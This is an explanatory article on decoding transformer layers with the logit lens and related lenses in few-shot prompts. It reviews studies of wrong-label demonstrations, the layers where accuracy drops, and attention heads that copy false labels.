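# Layer-by-Layer Token Decoding in Few-Shot Language Model Experiments

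## Few-shot prompts and how a layer is decoded into tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before a final step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That step normally runs only after the last layer, but researchers can also run it on the output of earlier layers. This gives a set of probable tokens for each layer, which shows how the prediction changes from one layer to the next.

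Layer-by-layer decoding belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers have often applied it to prompts that contain a few solved examples of a task, because a model can pick up a new task from such examples alone, with no change to its weights. By decoding each layer, researchers can look for the depth at which the answer appears and the tokens that appear in earlier layers. The results vary with the wording of the labels, the decoder, the model and the rule for scoring a list of tokens.

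### The parts of a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved examples before the case it must solve. Here is one with four examples, for sorting film reviews by sentiment:

```
Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: I wanted my money back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The two leads are superb. Sentiment: positive
Review: Dull from the first scene on. Sentiment: negative
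Review: It starts slowly and ends beautifully. Sentiment:
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, meaning an input together with its label. "Positive" and "negative" are the label words, the tokens that stand for the two classes. The fifth line holds the query, an input without a label. The prompt breaks off after a colon, and that last token is the answer position: whatever the model predicts there is its answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, a study of prompts with wrong labels, write the answer as a conditional probability,

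p(y | u, x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k, x)

where u is an instruction that may open the prompt, each pair (x_i, y_i) is a demonstration, and x is the query. The prompt above has k = 4 and no instruction.

The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, not only to the two labels, so "the", "mixed" or a line break can be more probable than "positive". The experimenter restricts the answers to two classes when scoring.

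The experimenter also chooses the label words. For SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, Halawi and colleagues ran fifteen prompt formats. Some used "good" and "bad" as labels, while others used "Yes" and "No", or "0" and "5". One ended the query with the word "I" and used "liked" and "hated" as labels, so the kind of token at the answer position can differ between formats. Some words also span several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for model internals, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Since the answer position predicts a single token, only the first piece of a multi-token label can appear there. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping only items whose words are single tokens.

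### Hidden states as a running sum

The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt, and each layer revises it. The hidden state is this vector at one token position after a given layer. It has 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small chat model from Google with 34 layers. One pass over a prompt produces a grid of hidden states, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and someone could try to decode any of them.

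A layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The addition comes from two components: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Let h_0 be the vector with which a token enters the model and u_k the whole update that layer k adds. Then the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_ℓ

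The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the attention and MLP parts of this sum. It describes the running total, which researchers call the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The answer position comes last, so it is the only one with access to all four demonstrations and the complete query. The model also produces the next token from this position, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, calls the hidden state there the only one from which it can do so. The answer position is therefore the natural place to look for a developing answer. The hidden states at the demonstrations still matter because attention in each layer can draw information from them.

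After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the hidden state, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized state: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In short,

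p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

### Setting the later updates to zero

Stop at some layer ℓ before the end. The final state is the present state plus whatever the remaining layers will add, so the model's output is

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + ... + u_L))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, obtain the logit lens from this expression by setting all the remaining updates to zero. What is left is

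p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens decodes an intermediate hidden state with the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix. It needs no training or labelled data. At the final layer, ℓ = L, it reproduces the model's output exactly. At lower layers, it gives the prediction the model would make if the layers above added nothing at that position, which is why Halawi and colleagues describe it as a form of early exit.

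The first of the derivation's two unstated assumptions is that zero can reasonably replace the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues point out that the later layers may add something far from zero on average, and that the model may have come to rely on that average as a constant. Dropping it gives the unembedding matrix a vector unlike those it received in training.

The other assumption is that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer, though they need not. A network could rotate all its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation before using them. It would compute the same function as the unrotated network, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. The post that introduced the method describes this possibility and gives two reasons why directions might keep their meaning in real transformers. Each layer's output is its input plus a correction, so leaving most of the vector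 alone is easy to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small steps over a few big ones. The post presents this explanation as plausible and notes that some of its own observations fit it badly.

Other decoders transform a layer's state h_ℓ before the final normalization and unembedding. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) write these decoders and the logit lens as softmax(W_U norm(A h_ℓ + b)), where A is a matrix and b is a vector. In the logit lens, A is the identity matrix and b is zero. In the tuned lens, A and b are trained for each layer to match the model's final output. In the Jacobian lens, b is zero and A is the average linear effect of a layer's state on the final-layer states at the current and later token positions.

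### What the lens showed on GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*. The main example used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its input was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which is ordinary prose with no few-shot demonstrations.

The decoded tokens tended to pass through stages. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and still later ones gave better guesses, though for some tokens a stage was missing. After "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million" before the model settled on a comma. The true next word was "billion", so here the lens showed how a wrong prediction developed.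 In most cases the model's final top token already ranked high by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

The post also compared whole distributions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The distributions moved smoothly toward the final output, apart from one large jump right after the first layer, where the input token seemed to vanish. Readers objected that KL divergence gives different values in the two directions, and the author added a second set of plots measured from the input. The jump was much smaller in these plots, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

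One example is relevant to using the lens on few-shot prompts. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma", then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried enough information to copy the word, in some form or at some position where the lens did not reveal it. A token's absence from a middle layer's decoded output is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *interpreting GPT* also notes that the lens shows only some of what is in the activations. Its evidence consists of plots for a handful of passages, which the author read by eye.

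### Models that resisted

In May 2021 the author published a new notebook that applied the method to models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an open family of models from EleutherAI. According to one participant in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a discussion thread among interpretability researchers, the method gave decent readings for GPT-2 at every size but almost useless ones for GPT-Neo, where each layer before the last decoded to extremely improbable tokens. The readings for larger GPT-Neo models were somewhat better but still poor.

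The notebook tried a repair, which was to keep the last layer in the decoder. The state goes through that layer first, and then through the normalization and the unembedding matrix:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)))

Here F_L(h_ℓ) is the update that the last layer computes when it receives h_ℓ directly. Opinions differ on how well this works. The author wrote that the variant helped dramatically with some models, and a participant in the thread took the notebook as evidence that the lens works on GPT-Neo once the final layer is included. Belrose and colleagues call the variant only partly successful, and their plot for GPT-Neo-2.7B has no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their more cautious assessment seems right, at least for that model, because the plot is a concrete result and the other two statements are summaries.

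It is unclear why GPT-Neo behaves this way. A participant in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* noticed that its token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model, point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.96 in the 125-million-parameter version, compared with about 0.23 in the small GPT-2. Another participant traced this to a large constant that every embedding shares. Subtracting this constant reduced the similarity to almost nothing. The constant explains the odd embeddings but not, by itself, the unreadable middle layers. It does fit the suspicion that models can carry large constant terms that the logit lens handles poorly.

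Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top decoded token was often the input token. The lens was also systematically biased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two separately trained models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore look probable in the middle layers because the decoder is biased towards it, whatever the prompt. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, partly because early readings can be so badly calibrated.

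### Scoring a decoded layer

Decoding a layer produces tens of thousands of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every experiment has to summarize them, and the common measures describe different properties of the distribution.

The top token is the one with the highest probability. It is easy to read off, but using it alone ignores the rest of the list. The prediction depth is the layer after which the top token no longer changes.

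A token's rank is its position when all tokens are ordered from most to least probable, with 1 being the most probable. Rank can show an answer moving up across layers before it becomes the top token. Experimenters must specify which token they track, since the correct answer and the model's final answer may differ.

A token's probability is its softmax value. Unlike rank, probability depends on how much the scores differ, so a token ranked second can have a probability of 0.4 or 0.0004.

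Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the whole list. It is the sum of −p log2 p over all tokens, which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and about 15.6 bits when all tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely. Low entropy means the prediction is concentrated on few tokens, but it may well be wrong.

A label-restricted score compares only the label words. For a label y, it divides p_ℓ(y) by the summed probability of all the label words, and the label with the largest share is the answer. This suits classification, where only the labels are valid answers. But it always gives an answer, even at a layer where the label words together hold a millionth of the probability. Halawi and colleagues separately report the total probability of the label words and top-1 accuracy, which requires the correct label to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

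Calibrated accuracy corrects for the fact that models often favour one label whatever the input. On a paraphrase task with the labels "True" and "False", Halawi and colleagues plot a sample of thirty inputs in which "True" tends to get more probability than "False", whichever label is correct. Choosing the more probable label would then return "True" almost every time, although the probability of "True" might still be higher when it is the right answer. The calibrated rule, which they take from earlier work by Tony Zhao and colleagues, compares a label's probability on one input with its probabilities across the dataset. In a two-class task, a prediction counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above its median. With k classes, the threshold is the (k − 1)/k quantile, so with three classes the probability must be in the top third for that label. The rule assumes that the classes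 are equally common.

Calibration matters more in the middle of the network than at the end, because the logit lens adds its own bias to the model's. When Halawi and colleagues repeated their analysis of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, without calibration, accuracy in the early layers became much noisier and for some datasets did not rise above the baseline. Calibrated accuracy detects a signal about the class, but it does not measure how close that signal is to becoming the model's answer. A label can exceed its own median probability and still be very unlikely, so the model may not output the label when decoded from a layer with high calibrated accuracy.

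### One state, three answers

A toy model with three tokens and two-number hidden states shows how much the rules can disagree. Suppose the normalized state at the answer position of the film-review prompt, after some middle layer, is (0.6, 1.2). The table lists the unembedding rows. The score of "positive" is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the other scores are computed the same way. Raising e to these scores gives about 1.82, 3.32 and 6.05, which sum to 11.19, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. The last column gives each label's median at this layer over the whole dataset.

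| Token | Unembedding row | Score | Probability | Rank | Share among label words | Dataset median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| "negative" | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| "the" | (1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.54 | 1 | – | – |

The three scoring rules give three different answers for the same state. The top token is "the", whose row is the sum of the two label rows, so it scores higher than both labels whenever both have positive scores. Among the label words alone, the answer is "negative", with 65 percent of their combined probability. After calibration, the answer is "positive", because its probability of 0.16 is higher than usual for that label, while 0.30 is lower than usual for "negative". The entropy is 1.43 bits, near the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens, so this layer is far from a firm prediction.

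If the review is favourable, this layer's prediction counts as correct under calibrated accuracy and as an error under the label-restricted score. If the review is unfavourable, the reverse is true. The calibrated result also depends on other prompts, because the medians come from the dataset. With different medians, both labels could lie above their typical values, and the rule would accept either as correct. This cannot happen if the experimenter first rescales the two label probabilities to sum to one, because one can then rise only as the other falls.

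### Activation patching, and tokens the model does not use

All of these scores measure what a decoder can extract from the hidden states of an unmodified model. Pettyjohn and colleagues note that such observations alone cannot establish a mechanism. Researchers test whether a hidden state affects the output by intervening on it. In activation patching, for example, they replace a hidden state in one run with one from another run and check whether the output changes.

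Lincroft and colleagues explain the procedure with two prompts and three runs. The first run completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and the second completes the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the hidden state at one layer and token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that single state was enough to carry the difference between the two cities in this context. In their demonstration, the layer-20 state at "Tower" decoded to "France" as the top token and "Paris" only as the third, yet patching it in still produced "Paris".

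The same test works inside a few-shot prompt. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it five demonstrations of countries and their capitals, with Russia as the query. They then replaced the hidden state of the country token with the one from an otherwise identical prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it had no effect because the necessary information had already reached later positions. A patch may therefore have no effect because the information has moved on or because a second copy exists elsewhere.

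A decodable token can have no effect on the model's output for several reasons. It may be left over from earlier processing, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise in discussing probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states to predict some property. Later updates to the hidden state may outweigh it. Later layers also process the hidden state through their own weight matrices, which may not be sensitive to the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore pairs its logit-lens measurements with interventions.

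Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens still deserves more trust than a probe, because a probe may find the answer along any direction, while the logit lens finds it only along a direction the model uses to produce its final output. This is an advantage at the answer position, where whatever lies along a label word's direction carries through the running sum to the last layer unless something cancels or swamps it. However, a good part of the network could cancel or swamp it, and the argument does not show that the final answer depends on what the lens found at a middle layer.

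The toxicity visible in a component's decoded tokens can be a poor guide to how much editing that component will reduce toxicity. Using trained lenses on an 8-billion-parameter model, Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six types of component by how much toxicity the decoded tokens revealed, and again by how much toxicity fell when they edited each type. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43), though six items are too few to give that number much weight. The MLP outputs revealed the least toxicity, but editing them reduced it the most. The MLP inputs revealed a lot, and editing them made the text more toxic.

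Zahedi and colleagues studied a case closer to few-shot answering. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires an unstated intermediate step, and decoded the model's layers with the Jacobian lens. "Texas" was readable at the "Dallas" token, and again at the answer position at layer 25, shortly before "Austin" replaced it. Swapping the "Texas" component of the hidden state at the "Dallas" token for "California" at layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento". Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases. "Texas" was just as readable at the answer position, where few-shot studies take most of their readings, but the edits showed that the model did not use it there.

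## Demonstrations with wrong labels

Swapping the labels in the film-review prompt, so that favourable reviews are marked "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", makes the model more likely to mislabel the query. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers where this happens. Because models often classify well without demonstrations, the researchers conjectured that a model given wrong demonstrations computes the right answer internally but still imitates the prompt. If so, a middle layer should decode to the right answer more often than the final layer.

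### Datasets, models and labels

The experiment used fourteen text classification datasets: three on sentiment, four on hate speech or the stance of a tweet, two on paraphrase, two on whether one sentence follows from another, and three on the topic of a text or question. The researchers added a toy task, Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into categories. For example, "onions" is a plant or vegetable, "hockey" is a sport, and "horse" is an animal.

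The researchers tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. Eight were plain pretrained models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia. The other three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX further trained to follow instructions. For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40, or to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text.

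The demonstrations had correct labels or one of three kinds of misleading labels. Permuted labels rotate the classes, so in one prompt every positive text might be labeled "neutral", every neutral text "negative" and every negative text "positive". The rotation is the same throughout a prompt but changes between prompts. Random labels have no such pattern. In half-correct prompts, half the demonstrations have correct labels and half have permuted ones. The score is calibrated accuracy, always measured against the true class, so a model that learns the rotation perfectly and applies it to the query gets the query wrong.

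At the final layer, all three kinds of misleading label reduced accuracy. With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, random labels by 15 and half-correct labels by 12. On most datasets, the loss from permuted labels grew with the number of demonstrations.

A model could lose accuracy because it copies the wrong pattern or because the prompt confuses it. To distinguish these causes, Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the rotation assigns to the query's class in the nine tasks with more than two classes. By 40 demonstrations, GPT-J chose that label twice as often as at the start, so it was at least partly following the pattern.

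### Where the accuracy curves separate

The researchers then decoded the answer position after every layer. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were correct. With permuted or random labels, it followed a similar course through the early layers and then fell. They call the point where the two curves separate the critical layer, and identify it as the first layer at which the accuracy gap reaches half its final value.

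The curves for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, separate between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The critical layer is 9 for Pythia-6.9B, 13 to 17 for Llama-2-7B and 10 to 13 for the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. This layer varies little across tasks within a model, which suggests that some general feature of the model determines it.

Under the half-value rule, the demonstrations have already had considerable effect by the critical layer. The gap also opens in the same layers where the label words become more probable. Before those layers, calibrated accuracy is calculated from label words that are still improbable, and accuracy is equal partly because the decoded layer barely favours any label.

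Halawi and colleagues call the fall in accuracy after the critical layer "overthinking", a term borrowed from work on networks that do better when stopped early. For each model, they compared one intermediate layer with the final layer under permuted labels on sixteen tasks: the fourteen datasets, Unnatural, and a version of SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B".

| Model | Layer decoded | Tasks on which it beat the final layer |
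|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 | 14 of 16 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 of 16 |

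The early layer wins more often than the final layer in every model, though in some only slightly. If the two layers were equally good, chance alone would give 11 or more wins out of 16 about one time in ten, and four of the models have exactly 11. The choice of early layer also differs from model to model, and making that choice after seeing the curves would make early decoding look better than it is. The early layer wins most consistently in Llama-2-7B. Halawi and colleagues take this as evidence that overthinking does not come from too little training, because Llama-2-7B's developers, unlike those of the other models, followed published rules for matching training data to model size.

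The choice of label words also matters. With permuted labels, accuracy rose and then fell in ten of the fifteen SST-2 prompt formats but not in four others. The remaining format performed poorly even with correct labels. All ten used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". The four exceptions used "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5, labels that do not describe a film by themselves. With "A" and "B", early decoding did no better than chance.

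### Removing the late layers

The researchers set parts of the network to zero to find out which late components lower accuracy. They zeroed whole layers, only the attention, or only the MLPs after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent, with standard errors of at most about 1.5 points.

| Model | Demonstration labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
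|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Under permuted labels, removing the late layers raised accuracy by 10.3 points for GPT-J, 2.7 for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX. If the two accuracies in each comparison were independent estimates, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gain for GPT-J is about five times that, while the other two could be noise. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but it cannot be made from the published errors.

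In all the models, correct and wrong demonstrations lead to different accuracies from some middle layer onward. The evidence that a middle layer gives much better answers than the final one is less consistent. This is well established for GPT-J, and Llama-2-7B's sixteen wins also support it, but the other two models in the table gained little on average. GPT-NeoX may have gained little because it was cut too late, after layer 32 of 44. The gap between correct and permuted labels was already 16.1 points there, compared with 16.5 at the end. Decoding GPT-NeoX at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks.

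Removing every layer after layer 16 gives the same output as a logit-lens reading at layer 16, so that column is not an independent test of the lens. The attention column provides one, because it removes only late attention and leaves the late MLPs running. GPT-J reaches 47.6 percent there, almost the same as with no late layers. Removing only the late MLPs raises its score by half a point. In GPT-J, then, the harm comes mostly through late attention, which can bring in information from the demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model computes whether a demonstration is correct only after the critical layer, so earlier attention cannot copy that information.

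Halawi and colleagues also found that decoding at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets in every model even when the labels were correct. The averages in the table show no benefit except half a point for GPT-NeoX, so larger losses on some datasets must offset many small gains, or the gains must depend on the exact layer. If early decoding helps even with correct labels, some of its benefit under wrong labels is unrelated to the errors. Halawi and colleagues point to a possible mismatch between few-shot classification and the next-token prediction that the models were trained on.

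### Heads that copy the wrong label

The attention in each layer consists of several heads that weight earlier tokens in parallel, each in its own way. Some are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for a looser version that finds earlier inputs of the same *class* as the query and copies their labels. They call these false induction heads because the heads copy a false answer when the labels are permuted.

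The search used a prefix-matching score, which for one head and one prompt is

PM = A_same − A_other / (number of labels − 1)

Here A_same is the head's total attention from the query to the labels of demonstrations in the query's class, and A_other is its total attention to the remaining labels. For example, Unnatural has three classes. If the query is "beet" and a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and 0.10 to all other labels, its score is 0.50 − 0.10/2 = 0.45. A head that spreads its attention evenly over three equally common classes scores zero. The score depends on the inputs' true classes, so it can be used even when all the labels are wrong.

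The scores, averaged over wrong-label Unnatural prompts, stayed low in the early layers and rose near the critical layers. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about one percent of the total. Across the fourteen real datasets, this cut the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9 percent on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points. Zeroing five randomly chosen heads barely improved accuracy under permuted labels. The researchers had chosen the high-scoring heads using only the toy task, so the effect on film reviews and news articles is good evidence that these heads do something general.

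The average hides wide variation. In the half-correct setting, the same removals changed the gap as follows, with negative numbers meaning that it grew.

| Dataset | Reduction from the five selected heads | Reduction from five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Poem Sentiment | 66% | 17% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 47% | 9% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8% | −38% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | −5% | 7% |
| SICK (sentence inference) | −20% | −11% |
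| Average of all fourteen | 15% | −17% |

On Ethos and SICK, the selected heads did worse than random ones. The average for the random heads is also misleading because it depends heavily on RTE, another inference dataset, where removing them more than tripled the gap. This result accounts for about 15 of the 17 points by which the average is below zero. Such percentages vary widely when the original gap is small. Without RTE, the random heads had almost no average effect, and the selected heads' advantage in this setting is about half the difference shown in the bottom row.

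The researchers also tested whether the heads raise the score of the wrong label by applying the final normalization and unembedding matrix to each head's output on Unnatural. For the five heads, the permuted label scored 6.5 logits higher than the correct one on average, while 100 random sets of five heads averaged a difference of −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is harder to interpret because normalization brings each head's output to a standard scale, whatever its real weight in the hidden state.

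Removing the five heads left more than half of the gap. On Unnatural, removing 15, 35 and then 75 heads helped further, so the five heads are only part of the mechanism. Halawi and colleagues also warn that zero may be a poor substitute for a head's output, just as it can be for the later updates that the logit lens drops, and that this alone can lower accuracy. They suggest using the head's average output instead.

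Gao and Gao (2026) do use averages in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies few-shot prompts with mostly arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, they found about ninety late heads that match the query's class to earlier labels and copy them. No head contributed more than 0.2 directly to the answer's score, so an answer that leads by 1.3 needs at least seven of these heads. A shortlist of five would miss most of the heads in a group this large.

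The choice of intervention can even reverse the conclusion, as Liu (2026) found with Pythia-1B in *In-Context Fixation*. The prompts had eight demonstrations that all carried the same wrong label. Zeroing the heads that most favoured this label did not restore the correct answer, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. But replacing the outputs of four heads with those from a correctly labelled prompt restored 87.6 percent of the lost probability. The five-head result for GPT-J is stronger in one respect, since zeroing helped there even though it can also do damage.

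### Does the model know the right answer midway?

Guessing would score about 37 percent on average across the fourteen datasets, which have between two and fourteen classes. With permuted labels, GPT-J scores 47.7 percent at layer 16, about 11 points above guessing, and 37.4 percent at the final layer. The middle layer therefore carries some information about the true class that the final answer loses. With correct labels, however, layer 16 scores 64.0 percent, about 16 points higher than with permuted labels. If GPT-J settled on the right answer by layer 16 regardless of the labels, its two scores at that layer would be the same.

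These figures are also averages over prompts. When accuracy falls from 47.7 to 37.4 percent, the share of answers that changed may be larger than the 10.3-point drop, since some may have changed from wrong to right while more changed from right to wrong. Under calibrated accuracy, an answer can also count as correct even when the right label is not the more probable one.

Whether the final answer is an error depends on the task the prompt sets. Permuted labels define a consistent task, and applying the rotation is a reasonable response to forty examples of it. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a case where the unusual answer is the intended one in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. Their prompts contained sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=, where the answer consistent with the demonstrations is 7. Gemma-2-9B got 86 percent of such queries right after sixteen examples.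 When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The heads that add the extra one are in late layers and attend to earlier answers, much as the false induction heads do, but here they help produce the intended answer, so "overthinking" would be the wrong term for their effect.

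Halawi and colleagues considered whether the model simply learns a new meaning for each label. They argue that permuted labels would then give the same layer curves as unrelated labels such as "A" and "B", but the curves differ. This rules out a pure relabelling, in which the ordinary meaning of "positive" would play no part. A mixture is still possible, in which the query's own wording makes "positive" or "negative" somewhat more likely from the middle layers on, and late attention adds the influence of the demonstrations, which in GPT-J is often strong enough to outweigh the effect of the wording. This account fits the layer curves, the head removals and the exceptions among the SST-2 formats. It also assumes much less about the middle layers than that they encode the right answer.

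### The logit lens compared with probes

A probe could have looked for the same information, but it can use directions that don't affect the model's output. Halawi and colleagues note that this makes it easy for a probe to reach high accuracy when the task is easy and the hidden state has thousands of dimensions. They point out that a probe would succeed wherever the lens does, but can also succeed where the lens fails. They place the tuned lens between the two because it trains one map per layer on general text instead of a new classifier for every task.

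Calibration uses the dataset to set a threshold for each label at each layer, so it adds to the logit lens a little of the fitting that a probe involves. The main result does not depend on calibration, since GPT-J still showed overthinking on a majority of the sixteen tasks without it.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, applied both probes and the logit lens to the same kind of prompt. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models had to infer an arithmetic operator from several demonstrations, one of which followed a different operator. Probes detected both operators in the early and middle layers, where the logit lens showed almost nothing. In the late layers, the logit lens showed both operators, at first with nearly equal probabilities (0.026 for the correct one and 0.025 for the other). By the last layer shown, these had risen to 0.39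 and 0.22.

Someone using only the lens would place the conflict in the last layers, while someone using only the probes would place it much earlier. The lens is more informative about when the operators become candidates for output, and the probes about when the information is present in some form. Neither method found a stage at which the model held only the correct operator. This is a real difference from GPT-J's results on film reviews, and the tasks probably explain it. A review suggests its own label, whereas without demonstrations these models could only guess the operator. The early advantage of the true class that Halawi and colleagues found may therefore come mostly from the query and the label words, and little from the demonstrations.

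### Newer models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiment on BLOOM and GPT-Neo in 2023, but nobody appears to have published the same layer curves for models released in 2025 or 2026. More recent studies cover parts of the question.

The effect on final answers persists. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations with swapped labels, and its accuracy on SST-2 fell to 47.4 percent, from 90.4 percent with no demonstrations. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduced *FakeContext-Bench*, which tests whether models resist misleading material in a prompt. Larger Qwen3 base models tended to do worse on it, mainly because of the demonstrations, and neurons in late layers pushed towards the answer that the prompt suggested. This is consistent with the late position of the false induction heads, but it does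 not show which answers decoding the middle layers would have produced.

Liu's study, the closest to a replication, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The prompt contained eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and a query that described a dog. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" in nearly 100 percent of cases. By layer 14, the share had fallen to zero. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and later layers override it.

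The 100 percent accuracy at layers 9 to 11 has a simpler possible explanation. Every test item was a dog, so a decoder with a constant bias towards the word "dog" at those layers would get the same score. Liu argues that the comparison with balanced labels removes any such bias, because both conditions use the same lens. The comparison does remove the bias from the difference between conditions, but there was no difference at those layers, and the claim rests on the high score itself. With balanced labels, accuracy also dropped from about 100 percent to 49. Decoding queries about cats at the same layers would have shown whether the decoder had this bias. Activation patching confirmed that replacing attention outputs with those from the balanced prompt restores the right answer. This shows where the harm occurs, but not that the middle layers had represented the item as a dog.

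The lens may also work less well on newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an experiment in which a statement in the prompt contradicts a known fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed almost no signal for either the true or the false answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of both answers' final scores appeared in the last layer. Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, had shown activity in earlier layers. A critical layer measured on a model like Llama 3.1 8B could be the depth where the lens starts to work, and the demonstrations might have taken effect well before it.

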